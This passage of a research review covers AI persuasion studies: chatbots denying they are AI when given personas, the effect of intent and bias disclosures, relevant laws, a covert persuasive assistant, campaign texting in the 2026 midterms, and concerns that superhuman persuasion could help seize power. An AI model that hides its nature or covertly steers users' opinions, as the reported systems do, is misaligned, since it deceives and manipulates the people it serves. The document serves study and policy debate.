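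When the researchers added one sentence telling the best models never to say they were AI, disclosure rates fell to between 3% and 27%. Claude Opus 4.6's rate fell from nearly 90% with no assigned role to under 5%. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of romance scams, three commercial models instructed to play a human never admitted to being AI in 300 attempts.

An agent may fail to disclose that it is an AI even when its operator hasn't forbidden disclosure. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025) tested 16 open-weight models with questions about their knowledge and expertise. The models acknowledged being AI in over 99% of replies under neutral instructions, but in only 36% when given the role of a professional. A campaign that named its agent Jane and described her as a local planner could therefore mislead residents without meaning to. Adding an instruction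 to answer honestly about their true nature raised disclosure from 23% to 67%, so a careful operator can do a lot to prevent this.

The same kind of line doesn't work well when the prompt also contains an order to lie. In *Disclosure By Design*, Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026) put a rule requiring disclosure at the start of such prompts, and the models still disclosed that they were AI less than 25% of the time. They want providers to build the behaviour into the model. While playing a role, the model could still answer yes to "Are you a maths tutor?", but it would never claim to be human when someone asked. An operator couldn't remove this safeguard just by leaving a label off the screen. But it wouldn't help people who never think to ask, and it covers only identity. A model could truthfully say that it is an AI and still hide that a developer had told it to promote taller buildings.

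### Saying that the agent means to persuade

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) directly compared identity disclosure with intent disclosure. In the study, a chatbot argued for one of 60 policies with each of 1,500 people in Britain. All of them were told that a campaign promoting the policy was behind the conversation. One group saw no other notice. Another saw a card and a permanent banner saying that the content was AI-generated. A third saw the same card and banner plus the chatbot's instructions, which included the side it would take, its method (using facts and evidence), and an order to conceal its goal.

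| What people saw | Average shift towards the policy (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| No notice | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 |

The AI label had no detectable effect on the shift in opinion, and the experiment was large enough to rule out an effect of more than 3.7 points. At least 98% of each group knew that they had talked with an AI, so the label gave people almost no new information. Of those who had seen no label, 30% remembered seeing one. Reading the instructions halved the shift. People who had read them argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative, though they weren't noticeably angrier. If Tomaino is right that people argue less with machines, disclosing the intent to persuade may restore some of the resistance that they would offer a human.

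The card contained several pieces of information, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered. The order to conceal the goal may account for much of the loss in persuasiveness. An agent whose card included no such order might lose less.

A more general warning also helps. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Before the conversation, some participants read a short paragraph explaining that language models can be instructed to persuade and may present information selectively. The models then argued about housing or one of 15 other political questions, usually against the person's starting position. Orchinik and Rand estimate that the warning reduced the change in opinion by 48%. In the second experiment, also telling people which side the model would take had no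 detectable additional effect.

The warning clearly worked, but the size of its effect is less certain than the 48% figure suggests. The pooled reduction was 2.1 points, and people who saw no warning moved by an average of 8.4 points, which suggests a reduction of a quarter. The two calculations weight the experiments differently, so neither fraction is exact. Some of the movement in every group was also probably regression to the mean, which a warning can't prevent, so the warning may have removed a larger share of the genuine persuasion than of the total movement.

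The warning didn't significantly reduce people's trust in AI in general. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show they became better at telling good arguments from bad ones, because they might have discounted everything the model wrote. A health service whose agent truthfully explains that a vaccine is safe could lose as much influence from such a warning as a campaign that makes up its figures.

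### Suspicions of political bias

Even an honest agent can lose influence because of what its opponents say about it. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) studied 2,144 Americans who held an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT was instructed to argue for the economists' view and remain truthful. Beforehand, some participants read a warning that its training data leaned towards the party they opposed. The strongest version of this warning added a photograph of OpenAI's Sam Altman with Donald Trump for Democrats or Nancy Pelosi for Republicans.

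Without any message about bias, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the strongest message, it fell by 0.86 points, which made the conversation 28% less persuasive. The share of people who completely gave up the belief dropped from 34% to 22%. People wrote more and argued harder rather than withdrawing from the conversation, which fits the idea that they were defending their side. They also became less willing to use AI to challenge their opinions again.

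ChatGPT argued for the same economic view with Democrats and Republicans, and each side heard that it favoured the other. Unlike the notice in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, this message about bias contained no information about the agent's real instructions. A politician could use the same method to protect supporters from an accurate agent as easily as from a deceptive one.

DiGiuseppe and Robison's result also suggests that disclosing the sponsor would affect people differently. Learning that a property developer had chosen the agent's viewpoint might put off a tenant but reassure a landlord. A respected sponsor might even make an agent more persuasive. Either way, disclosure would give the recipient a reason to ask what the sponsor stands to gain. None of these experiments tested the effect of naming a real sponsor.

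### What the law requires

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) of the European Union's AI Act has required providers of systems that interact directly with people to make sure those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious from the context. The Act defines a provider as whoever develops a system and puts it into service under their own name, so a campaign that builds an agent on another company's model may count as one.

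California's bot law, in force since July 2019, is narrower. It bans using a bot to mislead people online about its artificial identity in order to deceive them about the content of its messages, when the purpose is to sell something or influence a vote. A clear statement that it is a bot is enough to avoid liability. The law probably doesn't cover an agent that tries to change residents' minds about tall buildings when there is no sale or election.

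The EU's regulation on political advertising comes closest to requiring disclosure of everything a recipient would want to know. Advertisers must label political advertisements as such and name the sponsor. If they use personal data to target people, they must also explain how. But the regulation doesn't cover AI chatbots, as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out.

| Law | Identity | Intent | Sponsor |
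|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | Required unless obvious | Not required | Not required |
| California's bot law | Needed if a bot would otherwise deceive people to make a sale or influence a vote | Not required | Not required |
| EU political advertising regulation (doesn't cover chatbots) | Not required | The label "political advertisement" gives some indication | Required |

The two laws that apply to chatbots therefore require the disclosure that seems to affect persuasion least. They are still useful, because people may have a right to know what they are talking with even if knowing doesn't change their opinion, and an agent that admits to being a program can't pose as a rape victim. Disclosure also matters more on the phone, where there may be no label and a synthetic voice can sound human. But in a text chat where nearly everyone recognises the AI anyway, a campaign can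 comply with the law and remain just as persuasive.

Campaigns have little reason to disclose more voluntarily. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, people who saw the instructions also found the campaign's methods less acceptable and favoured stronger penalties for it. A campaign that disclosed its purpose while its rivals did not would lose influence and goodwill. A legal duty to disclose would remove that disadvantage because it would apply to every campaign.

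A duty to disclose intent would also need checks, because an operator trying to persuade people could describe its purpose as "informing residents". Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want intent disclosures to be binding and open to audit. An auditor could compare the notice with the system prompt and a sample of conversations.

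## Whether opinions change outside experiments

Disclosure rules matter only if people talk with persuasive agents in the first place, and in most of the experiments so far, researchers paid them to. An operator outside a laboratory has to find recipients who have other things to do. Its influence on public opinion then depends on three quantities: the chance p that a person has a persuasive conversation with the agent, the average effect d of that conversation, and the share r of the effect that is left when it matters, such as on polling day. The average change across everyone the operator hoped to reach is

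p × d × r

Suppose a conversation with a chat agent moves a person's opinion by ten points, one person in fifty has such a conversation, and 40% of the effect remains on polling day. The average change across the population is then 0.02 × 10 × 0.4 = 0.08 points, less than a hundredth of the conversation's initial effect.

Everyone who takes part in a paid survey experiment has the conversation, and researchers usually ask for opinions again within minutes, when little of any change has had time to fade. Such experiments are a good way to measure how much a conversation changes the opinions of the people who have it. They don't measure the effect on the public, because outside an experiment the operator must first get people to talk to the agent.

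The political scientist John Zaller made a similar distinction between receiving a message and accepting it, which Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) apply to chatbots in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. In their experiment with 5,198 people, Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition. Support for this and two related policies rose by 0.363 points on a five-point scale, and 57% of that rise remained five weeks later. A three-minute video of a teacher making the same case had almost the same effect, and 56% of it remained.

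In the *Science* experiments, about 40% of the effect remained after a month. In the contest with human experts, about a seventh remained after five to ten months. An operator who wants votes therefore has to reach people shortly before an election, when other campaigns are trying to reach them too.

### Eight weeks with a covert persuader

Velez and colleagues designed their basic-income experiment to see what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled, fewer than one in a thousand. The researchers had built their own assistant, with web search, file uploads and voice. Participants spent four weeks getting used to it through paid tasks such as planning trips, and could import their preferences from a chatbot they already used. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160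 of them into three groups:

| Group | People | Assistant for eight weeks | Conversation in the final survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert | 1,422 | Told to argue against the person's view of basic income when an opening arose | Unrelated subject |
| Control | 1,106 | Ordinary | Unrelated subject |
| Single conversation | 632 | Ordinary | Openly argued against the person's view of basic income |

All participants earned $4 for each week they had at least ten conversations, on any subjects they liked. Velez and colleagues chose basic income partly because few Americans seemed likely to have firm views on it, and partly because it could be mentioned in response to everyday questions about jobs and money.

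The assistant still had few chances to bring up basic income. The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the covert group to encounter the subject, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics story to every participant's news digest and put suggested economic topics on the home page. By the end, 60% of the covert group had had at least one conversation that mentioned basic income. The assistant had raised it in about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

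Over the eight weeks, the covert assistant moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations towards the side it argued, compared with the two groups that had used the ordinary assistant. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. If participants had been voting on a payment of $1,500 a month, the covert assistant would have shifted the result by about one percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The 95% confidence interval for the one-point estimate is −1.6 to 3.7 percentage points, so the covert assistant may not have gained its side any votes.

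The covert group was more likely than the control group to say that the assistant was biased (by 0.12 standard deviations) and that it was trying to persuade them (by 0.13). They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it, both by 0.11 standard deviations. These differences are small and only just statistically significant, and the group used and trusted the assistant about as much as the others did. But a company that tried this on its customers would risk losing some of them in exchange for an opinion shift of about one point.

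### Why rarity doesn't explain the gap

An obvious explanation is that the covert assistant rarely got a chance to argue. To allow for this, Velez and colleagues divided its average effect by the share of people it had reached. Being in the covert group raised a person's chance of having at least one conversation in which the assistant argued its assigned side by 51 percentage points. (This is a stricter measure than the 60% who saw basic income mentioned.) The effect on the people reached was therefore about

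0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

The calculation assumes that the covert instruction made no difference to people who never had such a conversation, which seems safe.

The tenfold gap combines a factor of two, because the assistant reached only 51% of the group, and a factor of five, because it had a weaker effect on the people it did reach. If it had moved those people by 0.36 standard deviations, as the open conversation did, the average for the whole group would have been 0.51 × 0.36, or about 0.18, which is five times the observed average.

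Part of that fivefold difference may be due to the effect fading over time. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, but some participants had last heard the covert argument weeks earlier. Among people who had an opening to discuss basic income in the 24 hours before the final survey, the corrected effect was 0.14 standard deviations, twice the overall figure but only two-fifths of 0.36. This comparison is only suggestive, because these people weren't a random group but had chosen to talk about money or work that day.

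The covert arguments were also much shorter. In a typical covert conversation, the sentences that named basic income totalled 54 words, compared with 212 in a typical open one. A person who asks for help with a budget can ignore two sentences about basic income, whereas someone in an open conversation has to answer the argument. Politeness towards the researchers may also have increased the open conversation's effect.

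Neither the models nor the hidden instruction seems to have been the problem. In a separate survey experiment, one open conversation about basic income moved opinion by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.82 with Claude Sonnet 5. In another test, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, which had a hidden instruction to be positive about it with some people and balanced with others. The positive version moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. A hidden slant can evidently change opinions when someone is already thinking about the subject.

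Velez and colleagues also found that people with more openings were no more persuaded. Participants whose earlier conversations had suggested the most openings had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for those with the fewest. But if each conversation had shifted opinion by the same small amount, the two groups' opinions would have differed by only about 0.03 standard deviations, too little for the experiment to detect reliably. The effects of repeated conversations could therefore still add up.

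### Could a determined company do better?

The covert assistant was probably more effective in the experiment than it would be in ordinary use, because people had weak views on the subject, earned money for chatting, and saw prompts that steered them towards economics. Economic problems came up in 1.8% of the platform's conversations, but other political subjects were much rarer, with immigration at 0.3% and abortion at 0.04%. Velez and colleagues also cite Anthropic's figures showing that elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026, five weeks before the midterms.

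Other features of the study limited the effect. The researchers deliberately kept the instruction restrained and used only a system prompt, although a company could also train a model to persuade or give it slanted sources. Participants had used the assistant for only a month, and the consent form had warned them that they might see persuasive information. The researchers dropped a second survey planned for four weeks after the first because the effect was so small, so nobody knows how long it lasted.

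A company that wanted a larger effect could raise the subject more often or argue harder, but users and auditors would then notice the slant more easily. People who had the open conversation were 1.55 standard deviations more likely than the control group to say that the chatbot was trying to persuade them. This trade-off is the experiment's best argument against the fear that a provider could secretly decide an election, though it is less reassuring about a very close election, where a single point could be enough.

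### Signing a petition

Many operators want people to act, and changing their opinions is only a step towards that. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could get people to sign petitions. The study used 14,779 people in Britain and eight real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A model argued for a petition for about seven minutes. To count as having signed, a participant then had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition.

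The persuasive conversation raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a conversation on a neutral subject. It also raised donations to the organisation by an average of eight pence. When people could earn more for the organisation by clicking up to 100 times, the persuasive conversation added only 2.3 clicks, and that result depended on a single petition about child poverty.

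The versions of the agent that changed opinions most weren't the ones that got the most signatures. The correlation between the effect on opinions and the effect on signatures was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and prompt in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. These figures are very imprecise because there were so few versions to compare. The first is compatible with a true correlation between roughly −0.5 and 0.5.

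The instruction to use information about the issue provides better evidence. In the first experiment, it raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other prompts, but it was no better at getting signatures. In the second, it was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures, adding 16.2 points. Asking people to plan exactly how they would act added 21.2 points, and a prompt that combined all the strategies added 23.7.

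This is less strange given that opinions moved mostly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already had. Someone who already favours nuclear disarmament has little room to change their opinion but may never have got round to signing anything. The agent mobilised these people more than it persuaded them, so a researcher who measured only opinions would have missed most of what it achieved for the campaign.

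The signatures were real, but participants gave them in an artificial setting. They had just been paid to spend seven minutes on the subject, and the petition came at the end. A willing supporter who sees a link on a busy day is much less likely to sign.

### Differences between models

The effect of a conversation also depends on which model the operator can get. In a second experiment by Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was about as persuasive as real campaign advertisements lasting 30 to 60 seconds. Newer models did better in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), which reports experiments with 19,145 people. On tuition for immigrants, four models released in 2025 raised support by 20.3 percentage points on average, compared with 13.5 for an advertisement. On the minimum wage, the models shifted opinion by 13.6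 points. A fault in the survey had replaced the minimum wage advertisement with a blank page, so its effect of 5.9 points is an estimate from the earlier experiment.

The second set of experiments compared four models from late 2025, arguing against each person's existing view. The figures are percentage-point changes in the share of people who took the model's side:

| Model | Overall effect | Told only to persuade | Told to persuade with information |
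|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.7 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 15.6 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 14.7 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 11.8 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

The overall averages have wide margins of error because the effects varied so much between issues and sides. On the minimum wage, where the estimates are more precise, Claude led Grok by six points, about three times the standard error of the difference. Claude had also come first and Grok last on most measures in the earlier test.

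The instruction to use information had worked well in the *Science* experiments, but it nearly halved GPT-5's effect. An operator therefore can't assume that a prompt that made one model more persuasive will do the same for another. Without that instruction, GPT-5 often suggested actions such as calling a state representative, and conversations with more of these suggestions showed larger changes of opinion. The suggestions may not have caused those changes, because a model may propose a phone call only once the recipient seems convinced.

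The comparison with advertisements also favors the models because the conversations took more of people's time. A viewer spends at most a minute on an advertisement, while these conversations typically ran to seven turns and more than 600 words from the chatbot. An operator with a small budget might still prefer conversations, but advertisements might achieve more for each minute of people's attention.

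### Texting voters in the 2026 midterms

In 2026, campaigns in the United States tried persuasive agents on real voters, mostly by text message. *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (Watson, 2026) describes agents that work from campaign-approved material, hold thousands of conversations in a day, record what voters care about and sometimes try to change their minds. Candidates who used them include Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, who told CBS News he was "personally pretty against AI". A Republican strategist says in NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* that a person nearly always writes the first text, and the AI takes over if the voter replies.

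Few voters did. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, quotes one campaign's response rate from the CBS report. A texting company called Vector Political gave its own figures to NPR, and Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) covers an agent that supported the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor:

| Who reported the figures | Share who replied | Share of those who carried on |
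|---|---|---|
| A campaign, to CBS | 1.7% | 10–20%, for an hour or more |
| Vector Political | 5–10% | 10–20%, for ten or more texts |
| Defend Our Courts, in Wisconsin | About 0.9% (over 10,000 of 1.1 million) | Not given |

An hour of texting may contain only a few minutes of reading and writing, so the people who "carried on" may have had a conversation about as long as one in a survey, or much shorter. Vector Political also counted few conversations for the 2.5 million texts it had sent, only 20,000 to 30,000, or around 1%. That share fits its response rates only if Vector Political left out the short exchanges.

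At the rates quoted from CBS, a campaign that texted a million voters would get 17,000 replies and 1,700 to 3,400 long conversations. If those conversations worked as well as the open one about basic income, which shifted a hypothetical vote by 21 points, the campaign would gain about 360 to 710 supporters. This estimate is probably too high, because a voter's choice of candidate is harder to change than an opinion on basic income, and some people who reply already support the campaign. A few hundred votes per million texts would matter only in a very close race.

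None of these reports describes a control group, so nobody knows what the conversations achieved. Taylor won easily, but she might have done so without the agent. To measure the effect, a campaign could randomly assign some of the voters who reply to its messages an assistant that answers questions without taking a side, then survey everyone. If 15% of the voters stayed for a long conversation and the effect on them was 21 points, the average difference between the groups would be about three points, and 4,000 people in each group would usually be enough to detect it. The Wisconsin campaign had enough replies for this, if most of those voters had answered a survey.

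The agents may also be useful to campaigns even if they persuade nobody. Vector Political's Marty Santalucia told NPR that campaigns had never listened to voters at such a scale. A candidate who learns from 20,000 conversations that people are worried about hospital closures can change a speech or a policy, and might gain more from that than from the agent's messages.

### The price of a persuaded voter

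Before most of this texting took place, Chen and colleagues estimated that, including the cost of getting people's attention, a campaign would pay $48 to $74 for each voter it persuaded with a chatbot, compared with $100 by traditional means. The published version gives the upper figure as $75, according to Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*.

The midterm figures make this range look plausible. If a text costs three cents (an assumed price), a million texts cost $30,000, and 360 to 710 new supporters would cost between $42 and $83 each. But this figure depends heavily on how many people the conversations persuade. If they persuaded 13 people in 100, about as many as the chatbot did in Chen and colleagues' first experiment, the cost per supporter would rise to between $68 and $136, and the advantage over traditional methods could disappear.

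A low price per voter also doesn't mean a campaign can persuade as many voters as it wants. The people most willing to chat answer the first text, so sending ten times as many texts won't bring ten times as many conversations. Chen and colleagues concluded that traditional methods were much easier to expand, so they saw little immediate threat to elections despite the chat agents' lower price.

Sending voters more texts may make later ones less effective. Jessica Alter, who chairs a group that helps Democrats with digital marketing, told NPR that political texting used to work until campaigns overused it. A voter in Ohio reported getting up to five such messages a day and not knowing who was behind them. Agents make it cheaper to answer voters who reply, so more campaigns will probably send texts, and voters may ignore more of them.

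### Election results and influence operations

Tadepalli finds no signs of AI persuasion in the midterm results. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it on the Republican side. If the advertisements had worked, one might expect Republicans to have beaten their polls, but the polls in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points.

This is weak evidence about persuasive agents. The advertisements involved no conversation, and both of the chatbot campaigns described above supported the liberal or Democratic side. Polling errors also have many causes, including who answers the polls and who votes. Under the generous assumptions used for texting, an agent that contacted every voter in a state would shift the result by about 0.05 percentage points, which is too small to detect when polls are off by four points. The results rule out an enormous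 effect from AI campaigning, but not a small one.

Tadepalli also points to foreign influence operations, which have strong motives and few scruples. OpenAI's first report on operations that used its models, published in 2024, covered five. None rated higher than 2 on the six-point Breakout Scale, which measures how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. Many used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. Of the three quantities, p was close to zero, so it hardly mattered how persuasive the posts were.

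That report describes much older models, and the operations mostly published posts and comments without trying to hold long private conversations. OpenAI can also report only the operations it detects, and an operation with a real following might have hidden itself better. Tadepalli's other example is a network of hundreds of fake accounts that argued for letting the chipmaker Nvidia sell to China. Tadepalli doubts that they changed anyone's mind, which is a reasonable guess, but no one measured their effect.

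### The dispute over real-world impact

Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, accepts that models are persuasive but calls this the "easy" part. Simon thinks it is harder to get someone's attention and to change an opinion they already hold. These obstacles would limit a health service that wants people to stop smoking as much as a politician who wants to mislead them. Tadepalli adds that experiments recruit people who have agreed to listen, let the model write long paragraphs, and present it as a trustworthy source. Canvassers, by contrast, have little time to get someone's attention before they are turned away.

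The eight-week experiment is the best evidence for their view, because the same researchers measured both effects in the same population. It also shows that frequent contact doesn't guarantee attention to the message. Users talked with the covert assistant at least ten times a week, but they were focused on their own tasks, and a remark about basic income in the middle of them had very little effect.

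Linch, a researcher at Forethought, agrees about the present. Linch defines persuasion broadly, to include deception, relationships and mass movements, and places AI's ability between that of a typical person and a typical professional, despite its victories over debaters and canvassers. Another reason for this estimate, given in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (Linch, 2026), is that people in industries that depend on persuasion seem to have adopted language models no faster than other office workers. Programmers adopted them very quickly once the models could do much of their work, and one would expect salespeople to do the same if AI could do most of their job better than they can.

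Linch nevertheless thinks AI could soon exceed the best human persuaders, and considers this one of the most important risks to prepare for. Linch has in mind an AI substantially better than Bill Clinton at politics or Zhou Enlai at diplomacy, not one that can hypnotize people or make an irresistible argument. Such a system might help people or AIs seize power, or leave the public with false beliefs when good decisions matter most. Linch wrote most of the essay before recent reports that AI research is speeding up, and now thinks superhuman persuasion is somewhat less likely to arrive before AI can fully automate that research.

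The strongest evidence for this worry is how quickly the conversations themselves have improved. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, chatbots went from matching campaign advertisements to clearly beating them within one generation of models. Experiments may also understate what models can do, because researchers can't let them lie freely or try to persuade someone for months. The covert accounts on r/ChangeMyView were run with fewer scruples, and they did better than expected from contractors' ratings of GPT-4o's arguments. But all of this evidence concerns d, and none of it shows that models are getting better at winning an audience.

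The two sides disagree most about whether chat agents will get better at winning people's attention outside experiments. Simon and Tadepalli treat attention as an obstacle between a persuasive model and the public. Linch counts winning attention and building relationships among the skills of persuasion, so a better persuader would also be better at getting people to listen. Some politicians and preachers draw crowds that others with equally good arguments can't, which supports Linch's view. But people have limited time, and if every campaign had an agent that was good at getting attention, the agents would compete for it.

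Attention is also less of an obstacle when an operator needs to persuade only a few people. One of Linch's examples is making generals believe that all the other generals support a coup. Response rates among millions of voters are little guide to a case like that, because an official who consults an assistant every day already gives it the attention that a campaign has to buy. The eight-week experiment is closer to this situation, and its small effect is mildly reassuring. But the assistant in that experiment could make only a brief remark on one subject when an opening arose, while an assistant whose job is to discuss the decision itself wouldn't need to wait for an opening.
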